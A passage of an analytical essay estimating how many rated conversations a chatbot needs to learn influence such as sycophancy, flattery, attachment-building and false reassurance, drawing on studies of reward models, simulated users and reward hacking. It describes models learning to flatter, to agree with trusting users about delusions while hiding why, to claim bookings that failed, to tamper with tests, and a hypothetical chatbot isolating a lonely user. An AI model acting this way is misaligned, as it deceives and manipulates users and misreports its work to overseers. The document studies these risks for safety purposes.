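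Spotify had the same problem with podcasts. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare it to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. They report that big A/B tests often can't distinguish the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations from ordinary variation in user behavior.

Their solution relied on the hypothesis that recommendations work by starting listening habits. They predicted how often a user would return to the recommended podcast, rather than the user's total listening. This excluded most of the unrelated noise. In offline experiments, the method reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with generic methods. In one live test, it raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

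The method still had to wait 60 days to learn about a new podcast. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) shortened the wait by updating the prediction of 60-day listening as each day's data came in. In a live test, recently released podcasts got over 50% more 60-day listening per recommendation shown than under the older method. A simpler surrogate, whether the listener came back the next day, did poorly in their simulations.

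These results support the sceptic's doubts about training directly on return visits, at least without enormous amounts of data. They also show that developers can avoid the problem if they know something about what brings people back. None of the three teams tried to separate the effects of better service from changes in the users themselves, so the gains are evidence about learning from delayed rewards rather than about influence.

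A chatbot developer would need a comparable hypothesis, since a conversation has no equivalent of a podcast that the user can return to. For example, a developer might notice that people who share personal troubles in their first week are more likely to be subscribers three months later, and start rewarding conversations in which users confide. The chatbot would then be rewarded during a conversation for building attachment across sessions, which a rating at the end of one conversation does not reward. It could learn from a few thousand conversations, instead of millions, how to get users to confide. The developer would still have to test on live users, as the Google team did, whether this brings more people back.

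### Credit for each turn

Developers can reduce the noise by giving each turn its own reward. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on simulated users and based each turn's reward on the user's next message. Everything the agent had done since the user's previous message got a positive score if the user confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied information the agent had asked for, and a negative score if the user asked for clarification, challenged the solution or changed their mind. The researchers compared these scores across several attempts at the same task and added the result, at half weight, to the usual advantage for completing the task.

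Across nine test domains, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 40.6% of tasks when it trained on the reactions as well as the outcome, compared with 34.7% when it trained on the outcome alone. A 14-billion-parameter model completed 52.7%, compared with 42.5%. The largest gains were in telecoms support, where users try things on their own phones and report what happened. For the smaller model, shifting the reactions by one turn or randomising them removed the whole gain, so the gain depended on matching each reaction to the right reply.

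The reactions could also help where comparing outcomes gave no signal. This happened in 39% of the groups of attempts for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one, because all the attempts in the group succeeded or all failed. Star ratings have more levels and would produce fewer such ties, so the extra feedback might help less with them.

This method would make some kinds of influence easier to learn. A user who hears that the flight is booked will probably say thanks and close the conversation, and the method counts that as progress even if no booking exists. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a program checked the final state of the database, so a false claim of a booking would have lost the outcome reward, but a star rating involves no such check. But the method wouldn't help a chatbot learn to make early remarks whose effect comes later, because it credits each reaction only to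 the reply just before it.

MICA, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on emotional-support conversations, scores each reply on the immediate improvement in the simulated user's state and also on the improvements in later turns, which count for 5% less with each turn of delay. GRPO used the same measurements but received their sum as one number per conversation, while MICA kept them separate. On the empathy test, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 15.7 to 28.2 with the single number and to 58.2 with separate credit. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 53.5 to 56.8 with the single number and to 68.4 with separate credit. Across all four models in the study, the single number produced between 22% and 72% of the improvement that separate credit did.

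The immediate part of the score matters most for the premise about early moves. For the first reply, the sum of all later improvements is nearly as noisy as one rating at the end. But a compliment changes the user's mood immediately, even if the mood affects the rating only much later. A simulator can measure that change before later turns add noise. *EIBench* (2026) describes a similar method, which computes rewards from a simulated user's emotions after each reply.

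Live users don't report their mood after every message, and Zhang and colleagues call their method's reliance on such frequent feedback a key limitation. A developer training on live conversations could use another model to estimate users' moods from their messages, but the chatbot would then learn from that model's errors as well as from users' reactions.

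## Adjusting for reward models and simulated users

The calculations so far assume that each rating trains the policy once, on the conversation that received it. Many developers instead use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the rating a reply would get, and then train the policy on those predictions. Others replace the users with language models. Either way, the policy can get a score for everything it writes, so the number of conversations people have rated no longer shows how much feedback the policy receives.

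### A score for every reply

A policy that trains on a reward model learns in two stages, and each stage needs its own calculation.

First, the reward model must learn the effect of a behaviour from past ratings. Pooling the ratings doesn't remove their noise. If a tenth of conversations contain a compliment, and compliments raise ratings by 0.02 standard deviations, the reward model needs about 111,000 rated conversations, as many as the policy would have needed. But these can come from any user and any earlier version of the chatbot, and the developer can reuse them for years. The reward model can therefore learn the effect of a behaviour that the current policy rarely shows, if the behaviour appears often enough in the logs.

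Then the policy writes new replies and the reward model scores them. Late trains and bad moods don't affect these scores. Suppose the reward model can predict a share *s* of the variance in ratings. If its predictions are right on average, a compliment raises the score by as much as it raises the rating, but the scores vary less, so the effect size grows from d to d/√s. The number of conversations the policy needs is then

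$$N_{\text{policy}} = \frac{z^2\,s}{p(1-p)\,d^2} = s\,N$$

With *s* = 0.1, the 111,000 conversations fall to about 11,000, and nobody has to rate them.

To test what a model learns from pooled preferences, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 68,000 ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023. Their method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model but pools the ratings in much the same way. One version learned only from everyone's preferences together, and another also learned a profile of each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people tried the models without knowing which was which and preferred both versions to the original model. The personal profiles added little.

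On a ten-point scale, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) and 0.46 higher for specificity. Ratings, which were out of 100, were 2.25 points higher for each point of sycophancy, 1.11 higher for each point of relationship-seeking and 4.88 higher for each point of specificity. If these associations are causal, the changes added about 1.1, 0.7 and 2.2 points to the average rating, respectively. The models became both more specific and more sycophantic, which fits the earlier calculation in which quality and influence don't cancel.

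### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment with heart reactions applied both stages to feedback from real users. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages got a heart, so Han and colleagues built a training set of 1 million messages in which 100,000 had one. Their reward model used up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the chance that the latest reply would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time. They also used it to score replies from ten versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in live tests.

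The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts between runs. Each run took about 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and four candidate replies to each prompt. A run therefore produced about 5 million replies, scored across the three rewards, in one or two days. Live users would have given only about 5,000 hearts to that many replies.

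The table shows the results, including those of the live test.

| Weight on hearts | Average predicted chance of a heart | Hearts in the live test, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21% | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.60% | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.93% | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The predicted chances are far above 0.1% because the training set contained so many hearts, but their relative increases of 18% and 33% can still be compared with the increases of 9.7% and 28% for real hearts. Much of what the policy learned from the reward model therefore worked on users too.

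The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so the 16% fall is hard to interpret. On this kind of reward model's scale, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a cheerful false answer could score as well as a cheerful true one. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped with this, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

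### What the farewells show

Such data can reveal even small patterns. Suppose 0.72% of all messages contain "bye", as in the original model's replies. If the word had no connection with hearts, it would appear in about 720 of the 100,000 messages with hearts, with a standard deviation of √720, or about 27. An excess of two standard deviations is 54 messages, so the data can reveal a phrase that makes hearts only about 7.5% more likely.

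Messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. That implies about 1,440 hearts on those messages, 27 standard deviations more than expected. About 560 hearts in total would have been enough to reveal a doubling, and Meta had roughly 180 times as many. This calculation treats every heart as independent, so the margin would be smaller if a few users gave many of them. A reward model could also miss a pattern that a count would reveal. Even so, the feedback was clearly not too sparse to reveal this habit.

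It is less clear whether the farewells influenced anyone. Han and colleagues found that users often give a heart to close a conversation, so hearts may have the same bias towards friendly endings that Nie and colleagues found in thumbs-ups. In that case, the policy learned to say "bye" because it raised the score, without getting any more hearts.

A farewell might also prompt a heart from a satisfied user who would otherwise have closed the app. This would take advantage of when users tend to react, without changing their opinion of the answer. The farewell would count as learned influence if the warmth of a phrase such as "sending love" made users fonder of the chatbot and more generous with hearts.

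The farewells can explain only a small part of the increase. In the strongest version, "bye" appeared in an extra 2.1% of replies. If each of these earned twice the usual number of hearts, they would have raised the total by about 2%, out of an increase of 28%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The average length of replies hardly changed. A warmer tone could please users by itself. Better answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, since helpfulness fell.

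Some of the increase could also come from how the team counted hearts. They measured hearts per message, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which could shorten chats. If a chat with one heart shrinks from ten messages to eight, its heart rate rises by 25%, even though the user is no happier. A developer could check this by counting hearts per user. Adding farewells at random in the middle of chats would show whether they cause hearts.

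### What a reward model can't credit

The hearts experiment rewarded the policy only for the latest reply, as did the engagement training that Nie and colleagues describe. If a compliment in the second message makes users more likely to give the sixth message a heart, all candidates for the sixth message score higher, and the policy gets no credit for the compliment. Both set-ups can teach influence within a single reply but can't directly reward influence across turns.

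The reward model can also credit the wrong turn, because a user who clicks a heart late in a long conversation may be responding to an earlier reply. To study a related problem, Han and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset of annotators' choices between two replies. One model was trained on both replies in each pair, and another on only one reply from each pair, with a label for whether annotators had preferred it. The second was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between replies, and the gap shrank with more data. But the two replies always followed the same conversation, so the label depended on the last reply. The experiment doesn't show how well a reward model works when the rating depends on an earlier turn.

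Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to model than hearts. Hearts only modestly predict whether users return. Users whose share of hearts in their first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

A developer could train a reward model on whole conversations. An early compliment could then be rewarded if the conversation ended well. But the policy would have to generate whole new conversations for the reward model to score, and a person or a simulator would have to write the user's messages.

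### Rewards from simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's messages and often gives the rating too. It can rate every conversation, while people choose to rate only a few.

*EIBench* is both a test of how well chatbots handle emotions and a set of 2,009 training scenarios. In one scenario, a customer demands a refund after the deadline. In another, the chatbot plays a partner who has forgotten an anniversary. The language model Qwen3-Max plays the user and keeps two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion (*a*) and one for the state of the relationship (*t*). After each reply, it updates both numbers and writes the user's next message. The reward for turn τ is

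$$r_\tau = \frac{\Delta t_\tau - \Delta a_\tau}{200}$$

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 6 points and improves the relationship by 4 earns 0.05. The whole conversation also gets a final score, from −100 for a clear failure to +100 for a realistic success. Training combines the two:

$$A_\tau = A_{\text{final}} + 15\,(r_\tau - \bar r)$$

A_final compares the final score with those of other attempts at the same scenario, and r̄ is the average turn reward in the conversation. If that average is 0.02, the reply that earned 0.05 gets an extra 0.45. Replies that earned less than average lose credit. The adjustments add up to zero over the conversation, so they move credit between turns without changing its average credit.

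With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on scenarios it had not seen in training. With the final score alone, it reached only −4.9, a gain about 39% as large, and stopped improving after about 80 of 250 steps. Sparse credit was a handicap, as it was in MICA, but the model still improved in all four types of scenario.

The full run took about 29 hours and 32,000 simulated conversations. At a rating rate of 2%, a developer would need 1.6 million real conversations to collect as many ratings. According to the toy formula, 32,000 rated conversations are enough for a policy to learn a behaviour that appears in 10% of them and has an effect size of just 0.04. The simulator's scores are probably also less noisy than people's ratings, which would make the effect size larger.

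A simulated user can also reward false promises. In the refund scenario, the trained model asked what was wrong, then said it would log a request for a missing feature and apply a credit. The simulated customer calmed down. But the reward depends only on the customer's emotions and trust, so the model would have received the same reward even if the company never paid the credit.

The new skills carried over when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max. The trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training. It scored lower than with Qwen3-Max mainly in scenarios about comforting the user or building rapport, where ideas of warmth may differ between simulators.

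The evidence from people is less direct. In 4,416 comparisons, annotators playing the user ranked 15 existing models in much the same order as Qwen3-Max did (a correlation of 0.82). The models trained on *EIBench* were not among the 15, so the comparisons don't show whether people would like the changes training made.

### What may not transfer to people

What a policy learns from a simulated user may not carry over to people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, after which separate judge models gave a single reward. Training against one simulator, an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people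 used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred this trained assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons.

The researchers also fine-tuned a simulator on real users' messages. People preferred the assistant trained against this simulator to the original in 58.1% of comparisons. Both trained assistants learned from one number per conversation, so the difference came from how the simulated users behaved.

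The variety of a simulator's replies can also matter. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's reward rose while its real competence at the task fell, apparently because it had found phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that simulator. Making the simulator's replies more varied prevented the decline.

Simulated users also tend to be too generous. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale. This is less of a problem for training, because subtracting a baseline removes any bonus that every conversation gets. The effect size depends on how much the simulator's reaction changes when the chatbot behaves differently.

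Two studies measured this by giving simulators the first part of real conversations and comparing the next message they wrote with the real user's. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The table shows results for the main simulator in each study.

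| What the chatbot has just done | User's reaction | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a sales pitch (Chen) | Considers buying | 45% | 75% |
| Pressed the customer to buy (Chen) | Resists | 19% | 11% |
| Challenged the user's view (Huang) | Pushes back | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's view (Huang) | Pushes back | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed a view judged to be wrong (Huang) | Pushes back | 12% | 58% |

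The two simulators err in opposite directions. A chatbot trained on Chen's simulated customers would probably learn to pitch more than real customers like, while one trained on Huang's simulator would be rewarded less for flattery than it would be with real people. Real users pushed back 12 percentage points less often when the assistant agreed with them, but the simulator's reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Neither study trained a chatbot, though, and other simulators that Huang tested responded to agreement much more like real people.

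Kirk and colleagues found a similar mixture when they had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. Sycophancy improved a model's chance of being ranked first about as much with the simulated users as with people, but relationship-seeking helped only with people. Training on these simulated users could therefore teach a model to flatter while missing the reward that people give for acting like a friend.

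A simulator can also get the average reaction right and still be wrong about who responds. Chen told the simulated customers they could be impatient or uninterested. This nearly removed the average error, but mainly by making all the customers more reluctant. The simulator had been close to correct for customers who eventually paid, but now it made them too reluctant. A policy trained on such a simulator could learn to target the wrong people, even if the overall effect size looked realistic.

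A developer therefore needs two estimates of the effect size, and could get both by adding the behaviour to randomly chosen live conversations, then running the simulator from the same points with and without it. The change in the simulator's score shows whether the policy would learn the behaviour in training, and the change in users' ratings shows whether the behaviour would work on people afterwards.

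## Adjusting for what the model can already do

A reward model or a simulated user can score millions of conversations, but each score is still a single number. Some researchers doubt that training on these scores can teach a model much, however many it gets. Their argument is about information, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely.

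### How much a rating can tell the policy

If a share r of rated conversations gets a thumbs-up and the rest get a thumbs-down, each thumb carries on average

$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when r is 50%, 0.72 bits when it is 80% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. Hearts that users give to 0.1% of messages carry about 0.011 bits per message, because it is so predictable that a message won't get one. A five-star rating can carry at most 2.3 bits.

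A model gets far more information per token from training on text than from one rating per conversation. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token during most of its initial training on text. When it trains by reinforcement learning (RL) on long reasoning problems, it may write over 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. A chatbot that writes 1,000 tokens and receives one thumbs-up or thumbs-down gets at most 0.001 bits per token, about 1/3,000 of the figure for text.

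Ord concludes that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the narrow tasks it trains on but adds little general ability. He also warns that these figures are only upper bounds, and that the value of a bit depends on what it is about. Even without these caveats, his conclusion only weakly supports the sceptic's case, because getting high ratings is the narrow task that the chatbot trains on.

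*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested a practical consequence of the argument using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Even the smallest version, with 3 million trained parameters for a model of 8 billion, learned mathematics from rewards as well as full training did. The run on one dataset had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, which 3 million parameters could easily store.

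The same article explains why a policy gradient can't extract more. Each update multiplies the gradient term by the advantage. The gradient term comes from the policy's own text, so only the advantage contains new information about what earns a reward. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning might get more from each attempt, and that a policy that never earns any reward learns nothing.

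For ratings from people, the ceiling is far too high, because most of the variation in them is noise. In the toy policy, one conversation gives roughly

$$I \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{2\ln 2}$$

bits about whether a behaviour raises or lowers the rating. With p = 0.1, that is 0.006 bits for an effect size of 0.3 and 0.000026 bits for an effect size of 0.02. Getting one full bit therefore takes at least 170 conversations in the first case and about 38,500 in the second. The formula for N combines p and d in the same way, and gave 490 and 111,000 conversations for near certainty. So for a behaviour that the policy already shows, counting bits is the sample-size calculation in different units, and it adds no further obstacle.

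### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

A behaviour takes fewer bits to teach if the model already shows it often. Making a behaviour that appears in a share p of conversations appear in all of them takes log₂(1/p) bits. That is 3.3 bits for a behaviour that starts at 10%, and about 10 bits for one of 1,000 equally common styles. Dictating the exact wording of a 300-token message would take about 900 bits, at 3 bits per token. Teaching a chatbot to flatter is much more like choosing a style than dictating a message, because thousands of different compliments would work.

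Ten bits is the minimum needed to identify one style in 1,000, and reaching it takes ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A policy gradient samples styles at random instead, so it takes about 44,000 conversations to detect that a style with a frequency of 0.1% and an effect size of 0.3 is worth using more.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* how small a useful change to a model can be. They trained a model with 7.6 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and varied how many parameters could change. The 13 parameters in the title take up 26 bytes.

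| Parameters trained | Average of six mathematics tests | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 64.6% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 74.6% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 78.2% | 20.0% |

Training just thirteen parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. When it learned by imitating worked solutions instead of from rewards, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

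Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, for example towards longer solutions. Two details support this. The same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the set-up for the harder tests, so changes in how it approached or laid out its answers probably produced much of the gain from 76%. Llama models also needed about ten times as many parameters as the Qwen models in the table, whose initial training may have included similar problems.

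*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. On two mathematics tests, an add-on with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters, trained on examples from only 100 problems, matched the accuracy of a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which option the model picks at the few points where it was uncertain. The add-on learned by copying the trained version, though, so the result shows that the change is small but not that rewards alone would find it as quickly.

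A few bits of reward can achieve a lot because they concern the thing that training is meant to increase. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial by Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), points out that bits are a means to reward, not an end. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern spelling, names, facts and phrasing, and have little to do with any one task. Morris and colleagues add that when a model keeps sampling new answers, the features that earn rewards stay correlated with them, while everything else cancels out. Nothing in a worked solution distinguishes the features that matter, so a model that imitates one has to learn them all.

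All of these experiments used mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer and the reward has almost no noise. Star ratings are noisier, so a chatbot that learns from them will need many more conversations to find a change of the same size. The results are still evidence about how small the change can be, which is the point at issue in the information argument.

### How common influence is before training

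An influencing behaviour is therefore easiest to learn if the model already shows it when training on ratings begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured one such behaviour, sycophancy, at 13 stages in the development of five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They put a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", before a multiple-choice question. Every model moved towards the suggested answer, including those that had only learned to predict text, and the models moved further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong.

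The tendency to back down in conversation appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only on text mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, models trained as assistants switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

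A behaviour that already appears half the time takes the fewest conversations to learn, 1,600 at an effect size of 0.1. One that appears every time can't become more common, though it can become stronger. But these were short tests on small models, and real users rarely argue about multiple-choice questions, so the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified are a better guide to frequency in ordinary use. At the same effect size, a policy that started at the frequencies in that study would need 20,000 to 28,000 conversations to learn the mildly disempowering behaviours, and about 520,000 to learn the kind that could severely distort a user's beliefs.

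The model also starts with some ability to treat users differently. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained a model on questions from simulated users about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. Each question came with summaries of the user's past conversations. One summary revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically, for example by letting it grade students' papers unchecked. The reward favoured agreement with trusting users and sensible answers for sceptical ones. The model learned this distinction, and its written reasoning rarely mentioned why it corrected some users and not others. Before training, it had already sometimes agreed with the trusting users.

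The researchers also left the model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its instructions to raise the reward. The rewritten instructions often stated the same strategy in plain words, and deleting those words reduced the behaviour. The model therefore needed only a few sentences telling it when to agree, not a new skill. However, the experiment made the strategy unusually easy to learn, because half of the users were trusting, the clue was always in the text, and the reward depended directly on agreement. The result is weak evidence of how many noisy star ratings a model would need to learn the same strategy.

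### One habit or many separate tricks

A behaviour's frequency also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot's conversations fall evenly into 100 topics, and a compliment has a frequency of 10% and an effect size of 0.1 in each. If one parameter controls compliments everywhere, the policy needs 4,400 conversations. If each topic has its own parameter, it needs 4,400 per topic, or 440,000 in total. In that case, after the first 4,400 conversations, the signal in each topic would be a fifth of its random spread, and the net push on compliments would be upwards in about 58 of the 100 topics.

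Pooling works only if the behaviour has a similar effect in most contexts. If compliments raised ratings in half of the topics and lowered them equally in the other half, the updates to a single shared parameter would cancel out. Real models have some parameters that affect almost everything and others that matter only in particular contexts.

The experiments with tiny updates are evidence for the shared kind. Twenty-six bytes can't store a separate trick for each of the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, so the improvement must come from something that helps with many problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update to calculate guarantees that gains from training will carry over to new problems.

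Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a model had learned a habit of this kind from small contributions across a whole dataset. They studied a training stage in which an open model, OLMo-3-7B, learned to prefer one reply to another in about 260,000 pairs. The model abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time after it. Yet only 11 of the pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred reply did not give in to a false claim in any of those 11.

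The models that wrote the replies seem to have been the cause. In half of the data, a large model had written every preferred reply and a small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies brought the rate down to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, so each pair must have contributed very little.

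This shows that a model can learn a general habit from hints that no reader would notice. It is weaker evidence about learning from ratings, because the replies came from other models, and their wording can carry far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A chatbot that trains on its own replies gets new information only from the rating.

Such a habit is also limited in how far it generalizes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the patterns inside several models that accompany agreeing with a user's false claim with those that accompany praising the user. The two patterns were almost unrelated, and artificially strengthening one had little effect on the other behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes evidence from twelve models that sycophancy consists of several stable biases. Ratings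 that reward praise may therefore do little to make a chatbot endorse false beliefs. However, training can change both patterns together even if researchers can change each separately, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test training.

Experiments that did test it have produced conflicting results on how far exploitation spreads. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get high scores on programming tasks by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. But they had built this model to seek out flaws in a reward and avoid detection, which encourages exploitation in general more strongly than a star rating does.

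*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found much less spread in a model that learned to cheat from flawed programming tasks. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new programming problems, but only slightly on another set of programming problems and on written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note to please a crude grader. The evidence for pooling is therefore good within one kind of behaviour, such as agreeing with users on many subjects, but mixed across different kinds.

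### Strategies the model rarely tries

The information argument is strongest for behaviour that is new, specific and rarely sampled. A policy gradient can't reinforce behaviour the policy never produces, and the effect of a single chance example is lost in the noise. At z = 2, training needs about 44 examples of a behaviour with an effect size of 0.3, 400 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.02. The table converts these counts into the lowest starting frequency from which a training run could be expected to learn the behaviour.

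| Effect size (d) | 10,000 rated conversations | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 225 | 1 in 2,250 | 1 in 22,500 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.02 | None | 1 in 9 | 1 in 100 |

If a strategy requires a particular move in each of ten turns, and the model makes each move 10% of the time, the whole strategy appears by chance in one conversation in ten billion. A million conversations would almost certainly not contain it. The model won't learn the strategy from ratings if no part of it raises the rating on its own.

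Similarly, if a trick works on only one person, a chatbot can learn it only from that person's ratings. At a frequency of 10% and an effect size of 0.3, it would need 490 rated conversations with that person. If they rated 2% of their conversations, they would need to have about 24,500, or 67 a day for a year. A chatbot can more easily learn a rule for everyone who shows the same signs, as in the experiment with trusting users, because it can learn from all of their ratings.

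The argument that long plans are hard to learn is weaker if the model already tends to carry out the steps together. In the earlier example of a chatbot that isolates a lonely user, the three independent steps occurred together in 1 conversation in 1,000, and the policy needed about 4.9 million conversations to learn the first one. But a model trained on many stories about possessive lovers might take on that role just as rarely, in 1 conversation in 1,000, and carry out all three steps whenever it does. The plan is then a single choice with an effect size of 0.3, and the policy needs about 44,000 conversations to learn it.

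It therefore matters how often the starting model produces the whole strategy, and a developer can measure this by sampling conversations before training. If a behaviour doesn't appear in n conversations, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 22,500 takes about 67,500 conversations without a single case, and a classifier that rarely misses one. The developer can also ask the model to carry out the strategy. If it can't, even with clear instructions, ratings are unlikely to teach it to, but if it can, it may still never do so unprompted. The developer would also need to repeat the count during training, because a chatbot that has become warmer or more agreeable may try things the original model never did.

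## Checking the estimate against reported training runs

The calculations predict that a chatbot could learn some kinds of influence from a few thousand rated conversations and others only from millions. Reports of training runs provide a rough check on these predictions. Few include the number of ratings the model trained on, but they do show which kinds of influence researchers have seen a model learn.

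### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and trained it further in four settings:

- *Therapy-talk.* A user who is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft, tells a chatbot therapist about it and hopes for encouragement.
- *Booking-assistance.* A user asks for a restaurant table, flight, hotel room or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
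- *Action-advice.* A user who is undecided about something risky, such as skipping a medicine, asks for advice. Users who go ahead come back pleased and rate the next reply.
- *Political-questions.* A user asks a question that hints at their politics, and prefers answers that share them.

In most settings, a copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each conversation's reward was its average rating. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and doesn't need them in matched pairs. Every reply in a selected conversation got the same label, so this method also gave replies equal credit. The researchers then repeated the process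 with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

Each iteration used 160 conversations per "environment", which could mean a whole setting or one of the topics within it. If it means a setting, an iteration in the booking setting had 160 conversations, 20 of which got a thumb rating. If it means a topic, the four kinds of booking in that setting bring the total to 640 conversations, 80 of which got a thumb rating.

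Harmful behaviour appeared "within just a few iterations". Five iterations would be 800 or 3,200 booking conversations. Even the complete run, which continued until ratings stopped rising, can't have used more than 12,800, because the researchers had that many conversation openings for the booking setting and never reused one.

To compare this with the formula for the number of conversations, we need an effect size. A rating between 1 and 10 with an average of *m* can't have a standard deviation above

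$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{(m-1)(10-m)}$$

The average in the booking setting was 2.9 before training, so the standard deviation was at most about 3.7 points. Training raised the average by 5.4 points, or at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the harmful behaviour accounts for the whole rise, its effect size was at least 1.5. The table gives the same calculation for all four settings.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | Average rating before | Average rating after | Minimum effect size |
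|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Action-advice | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Political-questions | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 0.7 |

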